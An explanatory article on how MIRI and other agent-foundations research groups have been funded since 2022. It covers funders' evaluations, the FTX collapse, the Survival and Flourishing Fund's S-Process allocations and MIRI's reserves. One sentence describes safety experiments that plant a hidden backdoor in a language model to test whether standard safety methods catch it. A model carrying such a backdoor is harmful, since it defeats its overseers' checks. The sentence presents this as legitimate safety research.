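# How MIRI and agent-foundations research groups have been funded since 2022

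## What agent foundations is and who paid for it before 2023

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on agency, goals, decisions and reasoning. Its researchers want to make it possible to align very capable AI, which means building systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. The best-known organization in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Much of the field's work depends on donors because it is done outside universities and AI companies, by small nonprofits or individuals with grants.

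Around 2022 there were few such donors, and the largest preferred to fund experiments on existing machine-learning models, a very different kind of safety research. In November 2022 one big funder collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Funding for AI safety research grew over the following years, and most of it went to experiments.

### An agent inside its own world

The usual mathematical picture of a rational agent places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees a screen and presses buttons. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI model is a good theory of such agents. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the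 action with the highest expected reward. No physical machine could run AIXI, but it clearly describes ideal behaviour.

Emmy, the second character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that environment and cannot store an accurate model of it, and her own choice is also a fact about it. Even a trivial decision can therefore go wrong, as the "five-and-ten problem" shows.

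An agent that wants only money must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. A is the value of the bill it takes and U is the money it ends up with, so U always equals A. The agent knows its own source code and decides by searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This seems safe, since the ten is worth more.

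Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". If P had a proof, an agent that searched long enough would find it, compare 5 with 0, and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because the agent did not take the ten and logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove this can also prove P; in symbols, □(□P → P) → □P. So the agent does prove P, and it takes the five dollars. More thinking time does not help, because the long search produces the error. Ordinary probability has a similar problem. An agent certain that it will not take the ten gives that event probability zero, so the expected value of taking it becomes zero divided by zero.

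The banknotes represent any decision by a system that can reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant group the open problems under four headings. One is decision theory, which covers puzzles like this one. The other three are how an agent can model a world larger than itself, build a more intelligent successor that keeps the agent's goals, and avoid creating subsystems that work against it.

The fullest sympathetic account by a funder of why this research matters for building AI is *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, which the head of technical safety research at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in 2017. According to it, people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes sufficiently capable, and even small design mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers will make many mistakes if they have no satisfying description of how such a system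 should reason. On this view, the research is a kind of basic science aimed at errors that nobody has yet thought to look for.

Other AI safety researchers start with experiments on trained models rather than with theory. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) includes one kind of experiment in which researchers plant a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour, in a language model and test whether standard safety methods detect or remove it. Such a study can produce a numerical result within months, and another laboratory can repeat it.

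### Why funders find it hard to judge

Grantmakers have no comparable number for judging a proposal about self-reference. A theorem can be correct but irrelevant to any AI system that anyone builds, and few people know both the mathematics and the safety problem well enough to tell which theorems matter.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy carried out an unusually thorough evaluation of MIRI's research. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and had four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, assess the written papers. One programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In discussion, the advisers judged the combined output to be roughly what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

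It is less clear how much weight that verdict deserves. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about the research, but a funder cannot quickly tell such a prediction from an excuse. For one paper, Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer with a suitable background, and that reviewer thought the work impressive. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy turned down a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, recommended $500,000 instead, and called its doubts about the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative". In 2017, *My current thoughts* still put the chance that the work would prove very helpful at only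 around 10%, and reported difficulty getting crisp reasons for it from many conversations with MIRI.

Fundamental research is also slow, often taking years or decades to yield usable techniques, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its 2025 call. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* argues that safety grantmaking as a whole has no proper feedback loop, because the real test will come with very powerful AI, too late for funders to learn from it. Its author has helped projects raise about $2 million and so writes from the applicants' side. The review also accuses Open Philanthropy of relying on visible signals such as credentials. This would hurt theorists in particular, since many of them work outside academia.

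### The funders around 2022

Agent foundations research had six important sources of money. The grant sizes below come mainly from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which surveys grant databases and was last updated in January 2025. They cover all kinds of AI safety grants, not just agent foundations.

| Source | Whose money | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Median grant about $257,000 |
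| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Mostly Jaan Tallinn | Median grant $100,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Open Philanthropy, direct donors, other funds | Median grant $25,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried | From tens of thousands of dollars to $5 million |
| Cryptocurrency donors | Individuals, some anonymous | Rare gifts, often of millions |
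| Small individual donors | The public | Perhaps $1 million or more a year in all |

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was the largest funder. Its money came from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Its staff spent that money on many causes, and AI safety received about 12% of the $2.8 billion in the survey's count. SFF, which began making grants in 2019, uses an algorithm to combine the judgements of several evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up SFF largely so that he could truthfully tell people the decisions were out of his hands. LTFF made small grants that let one person study or do research independently. About 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so it was not a fully separate source of funding.

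The FTX Future Fund was the newest and most ambitious funder. At its launch in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The *Overview* estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety by August. Those grants included $1.5 million to Lionel Levine of Cornell University for alignment theory research.

Cryptocurrency made other donors suddenly rich as well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large risks, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, and MIRI also received large cryptocurrency gifts that year. Recipients could not count on getting another such gift. Small donors were steadier, but members of Giving What We Can, a group of over 8,000 people who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, gave AI safety only about $1 million a year by the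 survey's estimate.

### November 2022 and the empirical turn

The staff of the Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022. Their open letter warned that the fund probably could not honour many grants it had already committed, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the next day. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August.

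The larger loss was money that people had expected but never received. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* cites a Forbes figure that the FTX Foundation had given about $160 million across all causes by September 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written in 2023, estimated that funding across many causes was several hundred million dollars a year below earlier expectations. In September 2023, LTFF could usefully spend $450,000 a month more than it had in committed funds.

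The second shock came on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models became a product that anyone could use, and safety researchers could now study something that looked much more like the systems they had been worrying about.

Open Philanthropy favored experimental work even before then. In October 2021 it invited proposals for alignment projects "working with deep learning systems" in four areas: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and truthful AI. A project on embedded agents would not have fit any of them. The call led to $16.6 million of awards in April 2022, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, nearly all at universities.

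After ChatGPT's release, funding grew and its focus narrowed to language models. In November 2023, Cotra (2023) cited "surprisingly rapid progress" in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, which sought benchmarks of language-model agents and studies of what language models do in the world. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks of language-model agents. One reason it gives is that models were becoming capable enough for researchers to test predictions of risk directly.

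Open Philanthropy stated its priorities most clearly in its February 2025 call for proposals, for which it set aside about $40 million. It listed 21 research areas and starred eight favourites, all of them work on language models or on the inner workings of neural networks. It marked three areas with a dagger, meaning a "high bar", and applicants were better off avoiding them. Two of these were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, where a theory group would most naturally have applied. However, theoretical study of why networks generalise as they do had no dagger, and Open Philanthropy also wrote in the call that safety beyond human level seemed to require "a more principled theory". It acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew.

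Other new funding leaned the same way. According to the *Overview*, in late 2023 an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced a $10 million fund focused on testing models, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for topics such as interpretability. By 2025 the largest funder was so much bigger than the others that its preferences were hard to offset. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on estimates, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety of all kinds in 2025, compared with $35 million from SFF and $3 million from LTFF.

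### How a small research nonprofit lives

A grant's value to a research group depends on its terms as well as its size. An organisation can spend general support on anything within its mission, while a project grant pays for a stated piece of work. The 2021 call offered project grants of up to $1 million over at most two years, with a progress report every six months and no renewal, though strong grantees might be invited to apply for more. Those terms can work for a professor, because the university pays the professor's salary and the grant adds students and computing. They suit a theory group less well, because its main cost is its researchers' time and no outside employer pays for it.

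Reserves are the money an organisation holds, and its runway is how long they last at the planned rate of spending. A group that holds $1.5 million and plans to spend $1 million a year has a runway of 18 months. If it hires a researcher on a salary of $100,000, its runway falls to 15 months, because the new researcher costs about $200,000 a year by the *Overview*'s rule of thumb, which doubles gross pay to cover taxes, benefits and overheads.

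One-year grants make such a hire risky. The group may need months to find someone, who must then leave another job or move country for a post with no guaranteed second year. The next applications are due before the new researcher has much to show, and theoretical research may produce no results for several years. One-year terms are common in empirical work. For example, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (AISF, 2024), a December 2024 call from the AI Safety Fund, allowed at most one year and $500,000, and only for projects on frontier models. In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered two years of support for four to six more researchers at MIRI. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, told it that with a larger budget and two years of reserves he would spend no additional time on fundraising.

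Having to apply for funding repeatedly may also change the research. Mowshowitz argues that people who must keep justifying their work drift towards work that outsiders can understand, and he recommends unconditional grants to proven individuals. He lives on such support himself, so he has experience of the arrangement and a reason to favour it.

Many foundations and donors give only to registered charities, so groups without charity status may use a fiscal sponsor. This is a charity that receives the grant, keeps the accounts and pays the money out to the project, often for a percentage. Manifund, an online funding platform, did this for the campaign group PauseAI in an SFF round, as a Manifund staff member mentions in the discussion below *An Opinionated Review*. A public list of grants may show the grant under the sponsor's name, so a reader who searches only for the project can miss it.

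## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money and how much reaches theory

Nearly all of SFF's recommended grants are for general support, the form that best suits theory groups. SFF uses a procedure called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", to turn the judgements of its evaluators, called Recommenders, into grants. The money belongs to a funder, who was Jaan Tallinn alone in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. SFF's published tables therefore list recommendations, and SFF warns that a few may never become grants because Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete.

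### From application to grant

Applicants use one form to apply for both the full round and a Speculation Grant, a smaller grant approved by one of a group of trusted people whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has picked. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide to its 2026 round. An application usually needs a Speculation Grant to enter the full round. A Recommender can admit an application without one, but over 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.

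Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for SFF more than once, describes the next stage in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). He had well over 100 applications to judge and three or four three-hour meetings, and his decisions alone determined where about $1 million went. He read most applications once and usually spent no more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with even the most promising applicants. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or when he could check impressive work himself, and he admits that this favors insiders.

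Each Recommender gives every applicant a marginal utility function, a curve showing what one more dollar is worth at each level of funding. If a Recommender thinks a two-person group badly needs its first $100,000 and has little use for more, the curve starts high and drops sharply at $100,000. In 2021 Recommenders could not easily enter such a curve in the software, and applicants could get their first $100,000 more easily by asking for $500,000. By 2024 Recommenders could build the curve from straight segments, and Mowshowitz used this to reward modest requests.

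The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values giving each of them another dollar to allocate, and these curves set their budgets. The software then cycles through the Recommenders until the budgets run out. At each turn, one Recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant he or she most values funding further, given what that applicant has already received.

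Tallinn can adjust the amounts at the end, and he can also make grants on his own. Before the second round of 2023 ended, he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Recommenders' figure for the group was $223,000.

SFF normally deducts an applicant's Speculation Grant from the final sum it recommends. In 2025, CORAL, a small mathematical laboratory, had a Speculation Grant of $50,000 and a recommendation of $140,000, so it was due another $90,000. James Payor, an independent researcher, had a Speculation Grant of $210,000 and a recommendation of $202,000. When the Speculation Grant is larger than the recommendation, as it was for Payor, the applicant keeps the grant and gets nothing more.

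### Why one enthusiast is enough

In this invented example, Ruth and Sam are Recommenders with $40,000 each. The table shows how much each of them values the first dollar given to each of three applicants. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero once the applicant has $100,000.

| Applicant | Ruth | Sam | Average | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project on self-reference | 10 | 0 | 5 | $40,000 |
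| Training course | 6 | 6 | 6 | $0 |
| Chip security project | 0 | 10 | 5 | $40,000 |

Ruth places her first $1,000 with the project on self-reference. The next dollar there is worth 9.9 to her, still more than the 6 she would get from the training course. The value drops to 6 only when the project has $40,000, and by then she has no money left. Sam does the same with the chip security project, and the course gets nothing despite having the highest average score.

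If a single evaluator spent the whole $80,000 according to the average curves, the course would get about $35,000 and the other two about $22,000 each. Larger budgets would also help the course. If Ruth and Sam had $60,000 each, they would eventually give the course about $18,000 in total.

SFF designed the S-Process to favor projects that at least one Recommender is excited about. This should help agent foundations, because a theorist needs to convince only one person who understands the work, instead of several members of a committee. But that person has to be on the panel, and SFF changes its Recommenders from round to round. It also tells past grantees that earlier support does not guarantee more.

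### Tracks and the synthetic mean Recommender

Since 2024, each main round has had twelve Recommenders in three tracks. Six sit on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways AI could help people with little power. Applicants can flag their work for a specialized track, but Recommenders on every track may fund any eligible application. Mowshowitz, who sat on the Freedom Track in 2024, gave extra weight to applications about freedom but still funded other work when he thought it was better.

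A theory group can therefore get much of its money from a track whose subject has little to do with its research. This mattered more in 2025, when the Freedom Track grew far beyond its planned size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the track's three Recommenders recommended $13.99 million, compared with SFF's estimate of $2–4 million. The six Main Track Recommenders recommended $14.97 million, an average of about $2.5 million each, compared with about $4.7 million each on the Freedom Track. Fairness Track Recommenders recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than planned.

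The remaining $3.58 million came from the synthetic mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the Recommenders' curves. In the invented example, it would give the most to the training course. It directs some money to applicants the panel broadly likes, so a Recommender's lukewarm scores also affect the result.

### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF also began to recommend matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. The recipient chooses a deadline and a matching rate, which is the number of dollars Tallinn adds for each outside dollar and can range from 0.25 to 4. ACS Research, a group that studies systems of interacting agents, received a pledge of $306,000 at a rate of 1.5. To claim all of it, the group had to raise $204,000 by the end of 2025.

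SFF used pledges, which required grantees to raise outside money, to bring in more donors and make grantees less dependent on it. Applicants who accepted pledges got a boost because the algorithm counted the effect of that outside money. Pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, or 28%. They suit organizations that already have a following among donors. A pair of mathematicians with no fundraising staff would benefit less from a pledge than from an ordinary grant of the same size.

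### The size of each round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the totals through 2024. H1 and H2 stand for the first and second halves of a year.

| Round | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022-H1 | $8.06 million | Distributed |
| 2022-H2 | $10 million | Distributed |
| 2023-H1 | $21 million | Distributed |
| 2023-H2 | $21.29 million | Expected distribution |
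| 2024 | $19.86 million | Expected distribution |
| 2024, computer hardware only | $4.1 million | Expected distribution |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | Expected distribution |
| 2026 | $20–40 million | Estimate before the round |

An expected distribution is slightly larger than the sum of the recommendations because it includes Speculation Grants that exceeded them. In 2025 the difference was $0.59 million.

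SFF's largest single round was in 2025, but its largest year was 2023, when two rounds totalled $42 million. The 2023-H2 figure includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with its own evaluators and Tallinn as its largest funder.

SFF planned to announce the results of the 2026 main round in September and those of three themed rounds by the end of November. The themed rounds are for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and account for $6–12 million of the estimate. Agent foundations groups could realistically compete for the other $14–28 million.

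### Theory's share in 2025

Seven of the 2025 recommendations were for people or groups whose main work is agent foundations. Two, for $244,000 in all, went to AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. One, for $140,000, went to CORAL, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads. The other four were for the research of Sam Eisenstat ($593,000), John Wentworth ($258,000), David Lorell ($230,000) and James Payor ($202,000). The seven total $1.667 million, or 4.9% of the $34.33 million. The recommendation for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, was larger than all seven combined, at $2.035 million.

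This count omits MIRI because it was mainly an advocacy organization by 2025. Two MIRI executives were Main Track Recommenders. The count also omits ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that works on policy as well as theory. Adding ALTER's $82,000 would raise the share to 5.1%.

Four other recipients are harder to classify. PIBBSS runs a research fellowship that brings ideas from other sciences to AI safety. ACS Research does both conceptual work and experiments, and the Topos Institute applies category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, to many subjects. Timaeus uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop during training. Counting all four as theory brings SFF's total for theory to $3.88 million, or 11.3%, more than double the amount under the stricter definition.

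The two sets of recipients got their money in very different ways.

| Source of the recommendation | Seven agent foundations grants | Share of that source's money | Four wider recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $634,000 | 4.2% | $116,000 |
| Freedom Track | $691,000 | 4.9% | $2,097,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Synthetic mean | $342,000 | 9.6% | $3,000 |

In the S-Process, the synthetic mean, a simulated average evaluator, gave agent foundations about twice the share that the human Recommenders did. Many panel members must have put at least a fair value on the first dollars to these small projects, because the synthetic mean would have given them very little if only one or two enthusiasts had supported them. The comparison is limited because the synthetic mean had only $3.58 million to spend, which covered only the top of its list.

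PIBBSS, ACS Research, Topos and Timaeus fit the invented example much better. Three people on the Freedom Track supplied about 95% of the four groups' money. The groups received almost nothing through the synthetic mean, though this may be partly because Freedom Track money had already covered their most urgent needs. If that track had stayed within its planned $4 million, they could hardly have received as much.

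None of the seven agent foundations grants included a matching pledge. For the four wider recipients, $1.53 million of the $2.22 million was matching pledges, so they could count on less than a third of their total without finding other donors. About 37% of the agent foundations money had been awarded early as Speculation Grants, compared with 21% for the round as a whole.

### The rounds of 2023 and 2024

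The same counts for the two previous rounds show how unsteady this support has been. The 2023-H2 figures include Lightspeed's recommendations.

| Round | Agent foundations | Share of recommendations | With the wider recipients | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-H2 | $859,000 | 4.6% | $1.75 million | 9.3% |
| 2024 | $103,000 | 0.5% | $723,000 | 3.8% |
| 2025 | $1.667 million | 4.9% | $3.88 million | 11.3% |

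For 2023-H2, the narrow count includes three entries from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) table: the research group Orthogonal at $493,000, Payor at $266,000, and "Jha Agent Foundations Research" at $100,400. Including ALTER, which was recommended for $339,900, would raise the share from 4.6% to 6.4%. Some entries are identified only by a short title. One of these, "Hebbar Cognition Theory" at $269,200, may well be similar theory and would add another 1.4 percentage points.

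All the money in that narrow count came through Lightspeed. The S-Process Recommenders gave the three recipients nothing, but this is weak evidence that they disliked the work, because Lightspeed had already settled its amounts and SFF factored them into its own round so that applicants to both would not get too much. Orthogonal did receive an SFF Speculation Grant of $275,000, which replaced part of its Lightspeed money and brought its expected total to $713,000.

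Agent foundations almost disappeared from the list in 2024. The only clear case in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) is Eisenstat's research, at $103,000, all from the Freedom Track. A looser count would add $620,000 for Topos, ACS Research and Timaeus. A still looser count could include Simplex, which studies the internal structure of neural networks, and the Alignment Research Center, which does mathematical work on explaining what those networks do. Even then, agent foundations' share would be only 5.2%.

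SFF sometimes adds grants to its tables after publication, so an early copy could understate theory's share. The 2024 table, however, had the same recipients and amounts in May 2025 as in June 2026. The amounts in the 2024 and 2025 tables add up to the totals SFF gives, so no sizeable recommendation is missing from either. PIBBSS and ALTER do not appear in the 2024 table, but they could still have had Speculation Grants that year, since the table covers only applicants who also received a recommendation.

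The table does not show who applied, so it is unclear whether the low figure for 2024 reflects fewer applications from theorists or lower scores. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, wrote that he still considered agent foundations and thought more money for it had very large expected value. He gave it less weight than in 2021 because he had come to think that very capable AI might arrive soon and that the research would take a long time to produce results. He also found it hard in general to get people to back "a bunch of abstract math" on the chance that it changes the world. But he tried to favor organizations that other funders would struggle to understand, which should have helped theorists.

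In 2022-H1, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,274,000 for Redwood Research, which does experimental safety research. That was about 16% of the money distributed in that round, a larger share than theory received in any of these later rounds, even by the looser count.

### Dependence on Jaan Tallinn

All the money recommended in the 2024 and 2025 rounds was Tallinn's. The Future of Life Institute also contributed in 2023-H2, but its $1.5 million went to four organizations, none of them in either count of theory. Tallinn chooses the Recommenders and decides how much each can direct, so they don't amount to a dozen independent funders. His willingness to defer so heavily to the Freedom Track in 2025 probably helped PIBBSS and ACS Research more than any change in their research could have.

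His wealth is another source of risk. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have much of their money tied to the value of AI companies. Chen co-founded the funding platform Manifund and knows many of these funders, but he gives no figures. If he is right, a crash in AI stocks would reduce the money available to both SFF and the much larger Coefficient Giving at the same time. One commenter suggested that safety funding might matter less after such a crash. That may be true of funding for testing new models, but funding for agent foundations could matter more, since slower progress in AI would give slow research more time to become useful.

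Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that helped build the S-Process software, is trying to share the cost of grants among more funders. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a platform on which several funders can use the same evaluators. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. The platform had completed its first round by November 2026. It could introduce theorists to new donors, but those donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so it does little to guarantee a second year's salary.

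### What more money would have funded

After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how its Recommenders would have allocated a larger budget (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). With another $15 million, they would have recommended a further $450,000 for Timaeus and $260,000 each for Topos and ALTER. These are large amounts for these groups, and ALTER's is more than three times its actual recommendation.

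The agent foundations researchers would have gained much less. Payor's fiscal sponsor appears in the list with $40,000. Many other rows name only the receiving charity, and the sponsors of AFFINE, CORAL, Eisenstat, Wentworth and Lorell also handle money for unrelated projects, so the researchers' exact share is unclear. Counting MIRI's own row and every unlabeled row under those sponsors, the total would be at most $600,000. That is 4% of the extra $15 million, compared with the 4.9% they received in the actual round.

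The Recommenders apparently thought the round had already funded most of what they valued in these applications. Agent foundations may still have needed more money, because the simulation covers only people who applied in 2025. It leaves out researchers who had already taken other jobs because they saw no reliable way to be paid for this work. Also, an applicant who expects little from funders may ask for one salary when the work could use three.

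## MIRI from 2020 to 2024: large gifts, a change of strategy and spending from reserves

MIRI had the financial security that most theory groups lack. At the end of 2021 it held $29.6 million, enough for more than four years at that year's rate of spending, and its donors had attached few conditions to the money. It parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024, even though it could still pay for more than two years of work.

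### Income up to 2021

Open Philanthropy was MIRI's main funder in the years before 2021. After a cautious $500,000 grant in 2016, it recommended $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes much of this increase to one review. In it, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it skeptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field since 2016, so it worried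 less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy then made two larger commitments. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists the first as $2,652,500 over two years. The second, in 2020, was $7,703,750. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. MIRI (2020) called this the largest grant it had received. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year for two years, about 60% of MIRI's planned budgets.

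Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists its own share of the 2020 grant as $6,243,750. Open Philanthropy had expected Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, to contribute the other $1.46 million. It later ended its partnership with him, but other funders supplied his share, so MIRI received the same total.

The four grants add up to $14.6 million. The EA Forum page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total at just over $14.7 million as of July 2022, so Open Philanthropy can't have made another large grant to MIRI by then.

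MIRI's public fundraisers were shrinking over the same period, from $2.5 million in 2017 to $947,000 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019, when the goal was $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* offers several possible reasons, including a low price for the cryptocurrency ether and changes in US tax law. MIRI was also keeping most of its new research secret by default, and several donors told it that they disagreed with this policy or could not judge the work without seeing more. Chance may have mattered too, because one to four large donors usually had a strong effect on the total, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

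Other institutions added smaller amounts in 2020. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) puts the year's support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) at $903,000. Most of that was the $543,000 from Jaan Tallinn listed in SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020).

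MIRI received two far larger gifts in 2021, both in cryptocurrency, which it describes in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave ether worth $4,378,159. Both donors had also supported MIRI in 2017, another year when cryptocurrency prices were high.

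Together the two gifts made up 77% of the $25.8 million in contributions that MIRI received that year. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) notes that donors with cryptocurrency wealth have historically given a lot in boom years.

### Spending and reserves

The figures below come from MIRI's tax filings, which the news organization ProPublica publishes in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The last column is calculated from these figures by dividing net assets by that year's spending.

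| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | Years of spending held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.55 million | $6.05 million | $8.62 million | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | 1.2 |
| 2021 | $25.77 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $1.60 million | $5.33 million | $23.76 million | 4.5 |
| 2023 | $1.20 million | $6.88 million | $19.66 million | 2.9 |
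| 2024 | $0.60 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million | 2.3 |

These figures fit MIRI's (2025) range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year for 2019–2024. Spending peaked in 2020, when the team was largest and MIRI also paid to relocate staff during the pandemic. It was lowest in 2022, after MIRI had scaled back.

From 2022 to 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in contributions, which covered only 18% of its spending. MIRI was also the fiscal sponsor of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and SFF recommended $887,000 for that project in the second rounds of 2022 and 2023. If MIRI counted this money as contributions, it received only about $2.5 million for its own work over the three years.

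In December 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. Its tax filing roughly confirms this, with $16.5 million in total assets and $1.25 million in liabilities. The filing also shows $6.5 million in spending for the year, more than the $5.6 million MIRI had projected. Liabilities rose by about $1.1 million during 2024, so much of the difference may be costs that MIRI recorded that year but had not yet paid.

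Some of those costs may have been severance pay. The agent foundations team left at the end of June, yet the filing lists about $520,000 in compensation that year for Scott Garrabrant and $302,000 for Abram Demski, both members of the team. Garrabrant's compensation for all of 2023 was $207,000. ProPublica's summary does not separate severance from other pay, so this is only a plausible reading.

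### Six years without a fundraiser

MIRI first skipped its winter fundraiser in December 2020. Donations had been good that year, and its research plans were so unsettled that it preferred to wait until it could make a clearer case to donors. The cryptocurrency gifts arrived five months later. With more money and less research to pay for, MIRI did not need a fundraiser in 2021 or 2022 either.

MIRI planned to ask donors for money again in 2024 but dropped the idea when its reserves turned out larger than expected. It had spent less than forecast, and most of the reserves were in stocks and bonds, which had a year of good returns. Instead, MIRI published a short update, inviting donations but saying it did not urgently need them. It held its next formal fundraiser in December 2025.

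Because of the long gap, MIRI did not know how many of the people who had funded alignment research in 2019 would also fund communications and policy work. It had barely asked donors for money in these years, so the low contributions are weak evidence of what donors thought of it.

### The research program that failed

Agent foundations was MIRI's main work from 2013 until 2017, when MIRI shifted most of its effort to a new, more engineering-heavy program. In this program, MIRI looked for a practical way to build AI that people could align, without starting from gradient descent, the process of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. MIRI's spending grew from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020.

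At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They also thought the field was working against a deadline, and that a project moving too slowly should be dropped for one more likely to finish in time. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the program.

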